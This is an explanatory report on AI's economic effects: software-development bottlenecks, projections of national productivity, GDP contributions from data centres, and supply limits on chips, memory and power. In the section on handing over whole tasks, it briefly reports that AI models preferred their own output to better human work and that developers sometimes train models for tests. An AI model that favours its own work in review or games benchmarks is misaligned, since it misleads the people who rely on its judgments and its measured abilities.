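Demirer and colleagues tracked the gains through each stage of software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

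The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

| Stage | Code completion: measured | Code completion: formula below | Agents working alongside the developer: measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | (starting value) | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
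| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

Including autonomous agents, the total increase is about 180% for commits but only 30% for releases. These totals add up estimates from separate groups of adopters, so they don't describe one group that used all the tools. Some of the rise in lines of code may only be due to AI writing longer programs.

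Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. More code is of little use unless someone has time to test it, review it and prepare it for users. With the values they fitted to the data, a simple version of the model is

output of a stage = (0.75 × input<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25 × human effort<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

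All three quantities equal 1 before AI. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra input is a poor substitute for human effort. Code completion multiplies the lines of code by 3.28. If human effort stays at 1, the formula gives 1.54 for the next stage, a gain of 54%. Putting that result back into the formula gives the gain for the following stage, and repeating this step fills in the rest of the column.

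If a tool could write unlimited code instantly but did nothing else, the gain would be 59% at the next stage and only 9.4% in releases, after all five stages. Code completion already raises releases by 9.1% by the same formula, so better code-writing alone would add almost nothing further. Agents raise releases by more because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

The formula is only a rough guide. Demirer and colleagues fitted two values to five measurements, and the version above assumes developers can't move the time they save on writing code to reviewing it. GitHub data also miss much of the software that companies build for their own use.

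People may not use the additional software even after its release. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or users haven't found them yet.

### Review becomes the bottleneck

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the extra code put the most pressure on reviewers. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same developer.

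The company coped largely by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Code quality didn't visibly suffer. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these checks can miss faults that surface months later and code that becomes hard to maintain. If the company has such problems, the extra work they cause later will offset part of its present gain.

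The same thing can happen wherever AI speeds up only one step. In a 2026 survey of scientists by Codreanu and colleagues, many reported a growing backlog of untested ideas. An AI that suggests ten experiments in an hour doesn't help much if the laboratory can run only one a week. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer advises companies to look for where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there.

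### Handing over whole tasks

One way around these bottlenecks would be to give AI the entire task, including the checking. Epoch AI tested how close current models are to doing this with its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders applied the standards Epoch AI uses for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

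In a second round in November, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong and colleagues say such gaps between benchmarks and real work arise partly because benchmarks favour easily graded tasks and developers sometimes train models for the tests.

Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they can't yet replace a human reviewer on such tasks. Merali's participants also failed to preserve answers that were better than their own.

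As long as a person has to check the result, the time saved depends on both the model's success rate and the cost of checking. If a failed attempt is useless and the worker must redo the task, the average saving is

time saved = chance of success × time to do the task − time to instruct and check

Suppose a task would take a person three hours, and giving an agent instructions and checking its result takes 30 minutes. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks of about this length. At that rate, using an agent saves 11 minutes on average, or 6% of the time. At October's rate of 46%, it saves 53 minutes, or 29%. Doubling the success rate more than quadruples the saving because the 30 minutes spent on instructions and checking stays the same.

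If checking and instructions took 45 minutes instead, using the agent would have wasted time in March and saved 38 minutes in October. So a steadily improving model can seem useless for a particular job until it passes the break-even point, after which the savings grow quickly. This calculation holds only if the worker can recognise a failed attempt. An error the worker misses adds no work that day but may take far longer to fix once other work depends on it.

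## From time saved at work to national productivity

AI's effect on national productivity is still too small to separate from other influences in official US statistics. Projections of this effect over the next decade range from under 1% to about 20%, depending mainly on how much work AI will speed up and how much the remaining work will limit output. Spending on data centres has already raised US GDP, but by much less than early estimates implied, because most of the equipment is imported.

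### Adding up savings on individual tasks

Many projections start from Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy by that gain multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. If an activity accounts for 5% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy gains about 0.5%. For AI, the calculation is

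national gain ≈ share of tasks affected × labour's share of their cost × average saving in labour cost

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made this calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with 19.9% of tasks, that labour makes up 57% of their cost, and that AI saves 27% of the labour cost. The last figure came from experiments with call-centre workers and people doing writing tasks. Acemoglu also assumed that using AI would be profitable for only 23% of the exposed tasks within ten years:

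0.199 × 0.23 × 0.57 × 0.27 ≈ 0.007

The result is a gain of 0.7% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. Other economists expect more. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast of a 1.5% gain by 2035, which assumes companies adopt AI gradually. It also lists a 2023 estimate of 5% to 10% over ten to fifteen years, which assumes AI spreads as widely as information technology did in the late 1990s.

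### How Merali gets 20%

Merali used the same method with much larger savings. The calculation starts from the experiment's headline result, an 81.3% increase in earnings per minute, which makes a worker with AI 1.813 times as productive as one without. It then assumes that better models keep cutting task time by 8% a year, as they did in the experiment, and uses the fifth year to represent the whole decade:

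1.813 ÷ 0.92<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2.75

Workers would then be 175% more productive on exposed tasks. Merali expects AI to cost so little compared with professional wages that companies will use it for all of these tasks, so the 23% factor disappears:

0.199 × 0.57 × 1.751 ≈ 0.199

The first two numbers multiply to only 0.11, so a national gain of 20% requires an enormous boost on the exposed tasks.

Merali's 175% is an increase in output per minute, while Acemoglu's 27% is a reduction in cost. The two measures are nearly the same for small changes, since a worker who becomes 10% faster saves 9% of the time. But a 175% increase makes a worker 2.75 times as fast, which saves 64% of the time, and no worker can save more than 100%. The 81.3% starting point is also generous, because average time per task in the experiment fell by only 6%.

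| Version of the calculation | Change on exposed tasks | National gain |
|---|---|---|
| Merali's | 175% more output | 19.9% |
| Cost saving instead of extra output | 64% saved | 7.2% |
| Same, starting from the 6% fall in average time | 38% saved | 4.3% |
| Second row, with Acemoglu's 23% factor | 64% saved | 1.7% |

Dropping the 23% factor is the easiest of Merali's choices to defend. Acemoglu took it from research on computer vision, but language models are cheap for many office tasks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, even coding agents cost little compared with engineers' time.

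### When the savings are large

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. A large change also alters the activity's share of the economy, and the result depends on how easily buyers and companies can switch from other work to the work that has become cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. When it is one, a task's share of total spending stays the same whatever its price. When it is above one, spending shifts towards whatever has become cheaper.

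If *s* is the share of costs that AI affects, *a* is how many times as fast that work becomes, and σ is the elasticity, a simple version of the economy's output is

output = (s × a<sup>σ−1</sup> + 1 − s)<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>

Output equals 1 before AI, and workers can move freely between tasks. When the elasticity is one, the formula becomes a<sup>s</sup>. The table uses *s* = 0.113, the product of Acemoglu's first and third numbers.

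| Elasticity | Gain if exposed work is 10% faster | Gain if it is 2.75 times as fast | Gain if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 7.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.1% | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 12.2% | No limit |
| 2 | 1.1% | 19.9% | No limit |

The elasticity hardly matters in the first column, which is why the theorem works for small changes. Merali's 20% corresponds to an elasticity of two, so it holds only if the economy shifts strongly towards the kinds of work that AI speeds up. Demirer and colleagues fitted an elasticity of 0.25 to the stages of software development. Substitution may be easier across the whole economy, because consumers can switch between products, but judging by the software figure, a gain of 8% to 12% seems more plausible than 20% under the same assumptions about speed.

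As AI speeds up some tasks, the rest make up a larger share of costs. With an elasticity of zero, the AI-affected work falls from 11% of costs to 4% once it is 2.75 times as fast, so speeding it up further brings little. Extending AI to new tasks helps more. At an elasticity of 0.25, making the exposed work another ten times as fast raises the national gain from 8.7% to about 16%, while doubling the share of exposed tasks instead raises it to about 19%.

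The share could well grow that much. The 19.9% figure is based on a 2023 assessment of which tasks language models could speed up, made before companies had agents that could use other software. Merali's calculation also leaves out AI's effect on research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues think generative AI resembles both a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, and an invention that improves how people invent. If AI added 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth through new discoveries, productivity would be about 3% higher after ten years, and the gain would keep growing. For these reasons Merali suggests that 20% may be a lower bound, although the calculation's generous assumptions about speed raise the estimate.

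### A model in which compute replaces workers

Much larger effects are possible if AI does whole jobs rather than helping people with them. In GATE, a model of the economy that Epoch AI published in 2025, investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which allows AI to automate a larger share of tasks. Automation raises output, and companies invest some of the additional output in more chips.

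This loop can produce growth far faster than any country has experienced. In an ordinary economy, a company that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less. If chips can do the work of people, the supply of labour grows as fast as companies can build chips. Growth then follows roughly

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

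Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar of chips produces a dollar of output a year, the economy invests 40% of its output, and chips lose 20% of their value annually. The economy would then grow 20% a year (0.4 × 1 − 0.2). This is why growth in such models depends so much on how cheaply a chip can do a worker's job.

GATE's weak point is that its users have to assume how much effective compute it takes to automate each share of tasks, because no one has measured it. Merali's experiments don't help much to estimate this, since they measured how fast people work with AI. As in the simpler formula, tasks that AI can't do limit growth in GATE for as long as people have to do them.

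### How data centres enter the productivity figures

Investment can raise labour productivity, or output per hour worked, even if no one finds a better way to do anything. Economists separate the two sources of growth with an identity:

growth in output per hour = capital's share × growth in capital per hour + growth in total factor productivity

The first term on the right is capital deepening. Capital's share is the part of national income that goes to owners of equipment and buildings. Total factor productivity is the growth that remains after counting capital and labour, so it includes better methods but also measurement errors. Many versions of the equation add a term for changes in workers' education and experience.

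Data centres contribute through the first term. Epoch AI puts US spending on computing infrastructure at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026. Suppose spending stays at that level, the existing stock is worth 3% of GDP, it loses 20% of its value each year, and its owners need a return of 8%. Hours worked and the rest of the economy don't change. The calculation then has three steps:

- Each dollar of equipment must earn 28 cents a year, so the stock's share of income is 3% × 0.28 = 0.84%.
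- Depreciation takes 0.6% of GDP, leaving a net increase of 0.8%, so the stock grows by 27%.
- The contribution to output per hour is 0.84% × 0.27 ≈ 0.22 percentage points.

Fast depreciation makes this contribution larger than it would be for most other assets, because most of what a chip earns goes towards replacing it and output per hour doesn't deduct depreciation. An office building that loses 2% of its value a year needs to earn only 10 cents per dollar, so the same net increase would add 0.08 points.

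If chips never improved, constant spending would eventually stop adding to growth. The stock would level off at 7% of GDP, where the entire 1.4% of GDP spent each year would go to replacements. Output would be 1.1% higher than at the start, but the extra replacements would cost 0.8% of GDP, leaving the country only about 0.3% more to consume or invest elsewhere.

Better chips change the result because statisticians try to measure the quantity of computing equipment rather than the money spent on it. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, and chips therefore lose 35% of their value annually. Spending 1.4% of GDP a year then supports a stock of chips worth 4% of GDP, which must earn 1.7% of GDP a year. The stock's computing power grows 40% a year, which adds more than half a percentage point to annual productivity growth with no increase in spending.

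Official figures may currently show a smaller contribution than that, because shortages have raised prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that prices have risen for memory chips and other data-centre inputs. The calculation also assumes that the chips' owners earn the return they need. If the chips earn less, growth accounting still counts the investment's full contribution, and the shortfall appears as lower total factor productivity.

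### The computer boom of 1995 to 2004

US productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s as computers became cheaper and companies bought more of them. Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh divided this growth into its sources in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2008). Their figures are in percentage points a year.

| | 1973–1995 | 1995–2000 | 2000–2006 |
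|---|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening: information technology | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| Capital deepening: other | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Workers' skills | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Total factor productivity: making information technology | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Total factor productivity: rest of the economy | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| **Growth in output per hour** | **1.49** | **2.70** | **2.50** |

Making and buying information technology accounted for more than three-quarters of the acceleration in output per hour after 1995. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, had estimated the share at about two-thirds in a 2000 paper. Their later paper with David Byrne covered the whole period from 1995 to 2004, when output per hour grew 3.1% a year, up from 1.6% before. Over that longer period, information technology accounted for only about half of the acceleration.

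The difference reflects what happened after the investment boom ended in 2000. Companies bought less equipment, but productivity kept growing quickly as industries outside technology improved their methods. Growth fell back to about 1.6% a year after 2004. By then, nine years of faster growth had left output per hour about 14% above its earlier trend. Merali's 20% would be a larger gain than that of the whole computer boom, over a similar length of time.

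The United States will probably gain less from making AI hardware than it did from making chips and computers in the 1990s. US factories produced many of them then, so improvements in the hardware counted directly towards US productivity. Nvidia now designs its chips in the United States, but most of the manufacturing takes place in Asia. The gains from using chips don't depend on where the chips were made, because an imported chip becomes part of the US capital stock once a US data centre installs it.

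### Why the gains may come late

The computer-era productivity boom also came long after computers did. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth began to accelerate eight years later.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain such delays with the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a new technology, companies have to retrain staff, reorganise work and prepare their data. This is an investment, but official statistics mostly count its cost and not the asset it creates. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies are building these assets. It later grows too fast, because the assets help produce goods and services but are mostly missing from measured capital.

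Suppose a company with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, and sales fall to $9.5 million. Hours haven't changed, so measured productivity drops by 5%, although the five employees have created something of value. When they return to their usual jobs, the new system lets the company sell $10.8 million. Measured productivity has risen 14% from its low point, but the true improvement over the original level is 8%.

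Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software would have put US total factor productivity almost 16% above the official level by the end of 2017.

Companies appear to be at an early stage with AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. But weak productivity figures alone can't confirm the J-curve, because they would look the same if AI had little effect. Better evidence would be high spending on reorganisation now, followed by faster growth at the companies that spent the most.

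### How much AI investment has added to GDP

Building data centres affects GDP before anyone uses them, because construction and equipment purchases count as investment. Rubinton and Patro (2026) measured this effect for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*. According to Peerlabs' *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026), they found that AI-related categories contributed 0.97 percentage points to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 0.81 points from information technology in 2000. ColoradoBiz reports that the 2025 figure was about 39% of all growth, and that Rubinton thinks it is probably the maximum. The figure includes software, computers and research unrelated to AI.

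In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Harvard economist Furman (2026) gets a far smaller number by simulating the boom with FRB/US, the model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen to about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, which was 1.3% of GDP more than the trend from 2015 to 2022 would predict. In the simulation, this extra spending raises GDP in the third quarter of 2026 by only about 0.3%.

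Imports explain most of the difference between the extra spending and its effect. GDP measures what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

A company that buys a $40,000 chip from Taiwan adds $40,000 to investment and $40,000 to imports, so GDP doesn't change. Furman assumes 75% of the extra spending goes to imports. The remaining quarter is worth about 0.3% of GDP (1.3% × 0.25), close to the result of the full simulation. In the simulation, the extra demand also creates more income and spending, but the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response, which reduces investment in areas such as housing.

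The St. Louis figure is also a growth rate, while Furman's is an effect on the level of GDP. If AI investment adds 0.97 percentage points to annual growth for three quarters, GDP ends up about 0.7% higher. Furman's extra spending built up over a little more than two years, so a level effect of 0.3% corresponds to about 0.14 points of growth a year. Without the deduction for imports, the effect would be nearly 0.6 points a year. Most of the remaining gap to 0.97 probably comes from software, research and the spending growth that Furman treats as normal.

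| Estimate | Spending counted | Imports deducted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinton and Patro, first three quarters of 2025 | All software, research, computers and data centres | No | 0.97 points of annual growth |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | AI investment | Yes | About zero |
| Federal Reserve staff, first quarter of 2026 | Software, data centres, power and computers | Yes | 0.73 points of annualised growth |
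| Furman, mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Data centres and equipment above trend | Yes | GDP 0.3% higher |

The Goldman Sachs estimate comes from The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). Furman's own earlier calculation had helped spread the idea that AI was sustaining economic growth. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his finding that growth in early 2025 would have almost stopped without investment in data centres and information processing equipment. That calculation removed the investment but not the imports that went with it.

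AI spending can still contribute substantially to economic growth in a single quarter. For early 2026, Federal Reserve staff estimate that it supplied 0.73 points of the quarter's 2.1% annualised growth, even after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). Soto, Thieu and Allen, who made the estimate in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), note that the net effect varies a lot between quarters because companies often import equipment in bursts. Their estimate also depends on which categories they include.

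Rising share prices have added about as much to GDP as the construction has, because households spend more when their shares gain value. Furman finds that the two together raised GDP by about 0.6%. None of these estimates measures productivity, and Furman's simulation leaves out any benefit from using the data centres.

Other kinds of investment have meanwhile declined. Excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, real spending fell 22% on factories and 13% on offices and warehouses. AI may not have caused all of this, but capital deepening in data centres has come with slower growth of capital elsewhere.

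### US output per hour since 2019

Productivity has grown faster in recent years than in the 2010s. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In the third quarter alone, it rose at an annualised rate of 3.6%, as output grew 3.7% and hours only 0.1% (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Quarterly rates vary too much to show a trend.

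Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. That improvement is about half the size of the one during the computer boom. Most of it can't be due to generative AI, because OpenAI released ChatGPT three years into the period and companies adopted such tools later still. Growth in the latest year was also no faster than the average since 2019. Carollo and colleagues likewise conclude that the pickup mostly predates generative AI and that the technology has had a small effect on aggregate productivity.

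A moderate benefit would be hard to see in these figures. Rubinton and Patro report that 37% of US workers used generative AI in August 2025. If each of them saved 3% of their working hours and used all of that time to produce more, national output per hour would rise by 1.1%. Spread over the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release, that gain is 0.4 points a year. If workers turned only half the saved time into output, the gain would be 0.2 points a year, which is hard to distinguish from the usual swings in the data.

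The gain Merali projects would be much easier to detect. A gain of 20% over ten years is 1.8% a year, which would lift productivity growth from the 1.5% of the 2010s to more than 3%. No such increase has appeared in the data yet, but the ten years in the projection have only just begun. Acemoglu's 0.07% a year would be too small to detect even after ten years.

### Separating AI use from construction and the business cycle

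Output per hour can rise when demand is strong, even if methods don't improve, because companies often get more work out of their existing workers and machines before they hire. The data-centre boom raises demand, so it could increase measured productivity in this way even if no worker used AI.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity meant to remove this effect. According to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the adjusted measure grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose roughly 2.5%. Almost all of the growth in output per hour therefore came from more capital per hour, changes in workers' skills and more intensive use of existing resources.

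This is evidence against a broad improvement in methods, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. The part of AI's benefit that pays for the chips appears as capital deepening, which total factor productivity excludes. Unmeasured investment, as in the J-curve, would also hold the measure down for a while. One year is also a short period for judging a number that economists calculate by subtracting several uncertain estimates from another.

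If AI use is raising productivity, growth in output per hour should speed up most in industries whose tasks suit AI, after they adopt it. Soto and colleagues compared three groups of industries with different levels of exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services) than in the others, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent, with no clear break as AI spread.

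Even a widening gap would be hard to interpret, because the information industry includes companies that sell AI and software as well as companies that use them. A provider that earns billions from a new data centre with few employees raises the industry's output per hour, whether or not its customers save any time. Faster productivity growth in finance or legal services would be better evidence that AI use is helping, especially if it came without an unusual rise in demand.

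*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, takes a statistical approach to the same question. Its main model links AI to higher productivity and lower use of other inputs. The result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. The estimate should depend on that date even if the effect is real, since AI can't help an industry before people use it, but no one knows the right date for each industry.

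Goldman Sachs found productivity gains of about 30% in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). The executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed reported positive effects and expected larger ones, particularly in finance and highly skilled services. But the gains they perceived were larger than the measured gains, so such surveys probably overstate the benefit so far.

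Some of the difference between perceived and measured gains may come from the way statisticians measure services. They often infer a service company's output from its revenue, adjusted for prices. If a law firm uses AI to prepare contracts in half the time and halves its fees, its revenue per hour stays the same. Statisticians will find that output per hour has doubled if they record the lower price correctly, but they will find no change in productivity if they miss the price cut.

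## What limits the building of more compute

In late 2026, shortages of memory chips and of sites with enough electricity limit how fast companies can add AI compute. Money has been less of an obstacle so far. But the largest cloud companies now spend more than their operations bring in, so further growth depends on lenders and shareholders.

### What goes into an AI chip

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging joins the two, mainly through CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places them side by side on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does this packaging and makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs from which dies are cut. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

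Epoch AI compared the supply of each input with the amount that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used for their 2025 chips.

| Input | Supply | Growth in 2025 | Share used by the four designers | Time between use and shipment of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | 1.9× | Over 90% | About 8 weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion in 2025 | 1.9× | Over 90% | At least 8 weeks |
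| Advanced logic wafers | 3.2–3.5 million a year | – | About 12% | About 16 weeks |

The four companies used nearly all the packaging and memory, so they could make many more chips only after suppliers added capacity. Logic wafers were easier to get because most of them went into phones, computers and networking equipment, and AI companies could outbid the makers of those products. Logic dies make up only 13–14% of the cost of a chip's components, according to Epoch AI, so paying 50% more for them would raise the total component cost by about 7%.

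### Packaging, the first bottleneck

Packaging was the tightest limit in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC responded by expanding its monthly capacity from about 14,500 wafers at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025 (midpoints of estimated ranges). The research firm TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, as reported by techsoda, in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. On the same figures, the gap between demand and supply would narrow from about 20% to 10% during 2026.

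Packaging capacity is growing about 1.9 times a year, while the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5 times, so each packaged wafer has to carry about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before (2.5 ÷ 1.9). Faster chips can provide this increase. For example, Rubin performs 8-bit operations 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell, with the same number of large dies per package.

### Memory, the present bottleneck

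High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tightest limit during 2025. China had been a major buyer, and Samsung alone shipped about 7 million HBM stacks there in December 2024, just before new US export controls closed the market. US demand soon absorbed the supply that had been going to China, and by the second half of 2025 the four US chip designers were using nearly all the world's HBM.

Newer chips also need more memory. The GB300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200, so memory production must double to supply the same number of chips. The GB300 does 8-bit calculations 2.5 times as fast as the H200, so each gigabyte supports only about 1.2 times as much computing power. Rubin should ease the shortage because it has much more computing power than the GB300 with the same amount of memory, though this helps less with running agents.

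The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Ordinary memory, which the same suppliers make, also became scarce. Alderson, a software developer who writes about AI infrastructure, shows the price of one type of memory module rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

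*Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026), an Epoch AI analysis, reports that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion, or 13%, of Microsoft's capital spending outlook. Meta cited the same reason when it raised its 2026 range by $10 billion. Growth in spending therefore overstates growth in compute during a shortage. If a company increases its budget by 70% and higher prices absorb 13% of the new total, it gets only 48% more equipment (1.7 × 0.87 ≈ 1.48).

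Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. All three suppliers have sold nearly everything they can make, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines that print the circuits.

The shortage has slowed growth but not stopped it. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. Because the newer chips are faster, the combined computing power of each quarter's shipments doubled over the same period, to 2 million H100e.

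### Logic wafers, the next likely bottleneck

AI companies can't increase their supply of logic wafers indefinitely by outbidding other buyers. If their use doubled every year and total supply stayed the same, their share would rise from 12% to 48% in two years. Nvidia's Rubin chips will bring this limit closer because they move from the older process used for Hopper and Blackwell to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 already use.

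Making more wafers would also take longer to increase chip shipments than adding packaging would. Even on an existing production line, TSMC makes the logic die about four months before the finished chip ships.

### Building a gigawatt site

Finished chips need a building with power and cooling. The industry measures these sites by their electricity use. According to Epoch AI, a 1 gigawatt (GW) site draws about as much power as a million US homes.

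Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a 1 GW data center in two years or less. It measures from when it sees land clearing in satellite images or finds a permit to when the site's total power reaches 1 GW. Companies rarely announce when a building starts operating, so Epoch AI normally allows 150 days after the roof is finished for installing racks and networks. It estimates power partly from the cooling equipment visible outside, a method that could be off by a factor of two.

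According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest site has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. It has grown faster than power because chips do about 1.4 times as much work per watt each year.

The record for the largest site by compute rises unevenly because a few very large projects set it. In a schedule that Epoch AI published in June 2026, no site overtakes Colossus 2 until October 2027, when a Google site called Goodnight reaches 2 million H100e. The industry's total compute can keep growing in the meantime because companies are expanding dozens of other sites.

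Newer chips also provide more computing power from the same electricity supply. A 1 GW site can hold about 480,000 GB300s, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s, according to SemiAnalysis' figures for power use. The same site can hold 400,000 Rubin GPUs, equivalent to 3.5 million H100s, according to Nvidia's figures. With 16-bit numbers, though, the Rubin site has only a third more computing power than the GB300 site.

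### Connecting the site to electricity

A large electricity supply is harder to find than land. Before connecting a data center, a utility has to check that its network can carry the load, and it may need to build lines and substations. The transformers for such connections take more than a year to make, according to the investment newsletter *The Crossover* (scenarica, 2026). A developer can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, but it has to order the turbines well in advance.

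Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimates that the United States can add 20 GW of power a year through gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with him. He expects logic and memory to be tighter limits than power by 2030.

OpenAI and Anthropic could use much of that supply. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity and Anthropic had 1.4 GW, according to an internal OpenAI memo. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI give each company 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, so together they would add 7 to 9 GW in a year. If their capacity tripled again in 2027, they would add 20 to 24 GW, as much as Patel thinks the whole country can supply. OpenAI itself forecasts slightly slower growth, to a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027.

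Delivery delays have already affected spending. *The Crossover* gave a 25% chance to a scenario in which suppliers, rather than weak demand, slow the build-out. It suggested watching for a large cloud company to cut its spending forecast because of late deliveries. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside providers were late in delivering capacity. The cut was only 3% of its planned spending, so it's evidence of a delay at one company rather than a general slowdown.

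### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, up from a combined forecast of about $640 billion in January.

This spending has used up most of the four companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) was $62 billion over the latest four quarters, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

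In June, Epoch AI extrapolated the trends since GPT-4's release to estimate when capex would exceed operating cash flow. The quarterly cash flows in the table come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes a Financial Times report.

| Company | Capex forecast for 2026 (billion dollars) | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 (billion dollars) | When capex would overtake cash flow on trend |
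|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | −33.5 | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | −9.1 | Early 2027 |
| Meta | 135–145 | −2.1 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | 170 | +18.6 | Third quarter of 2028 |

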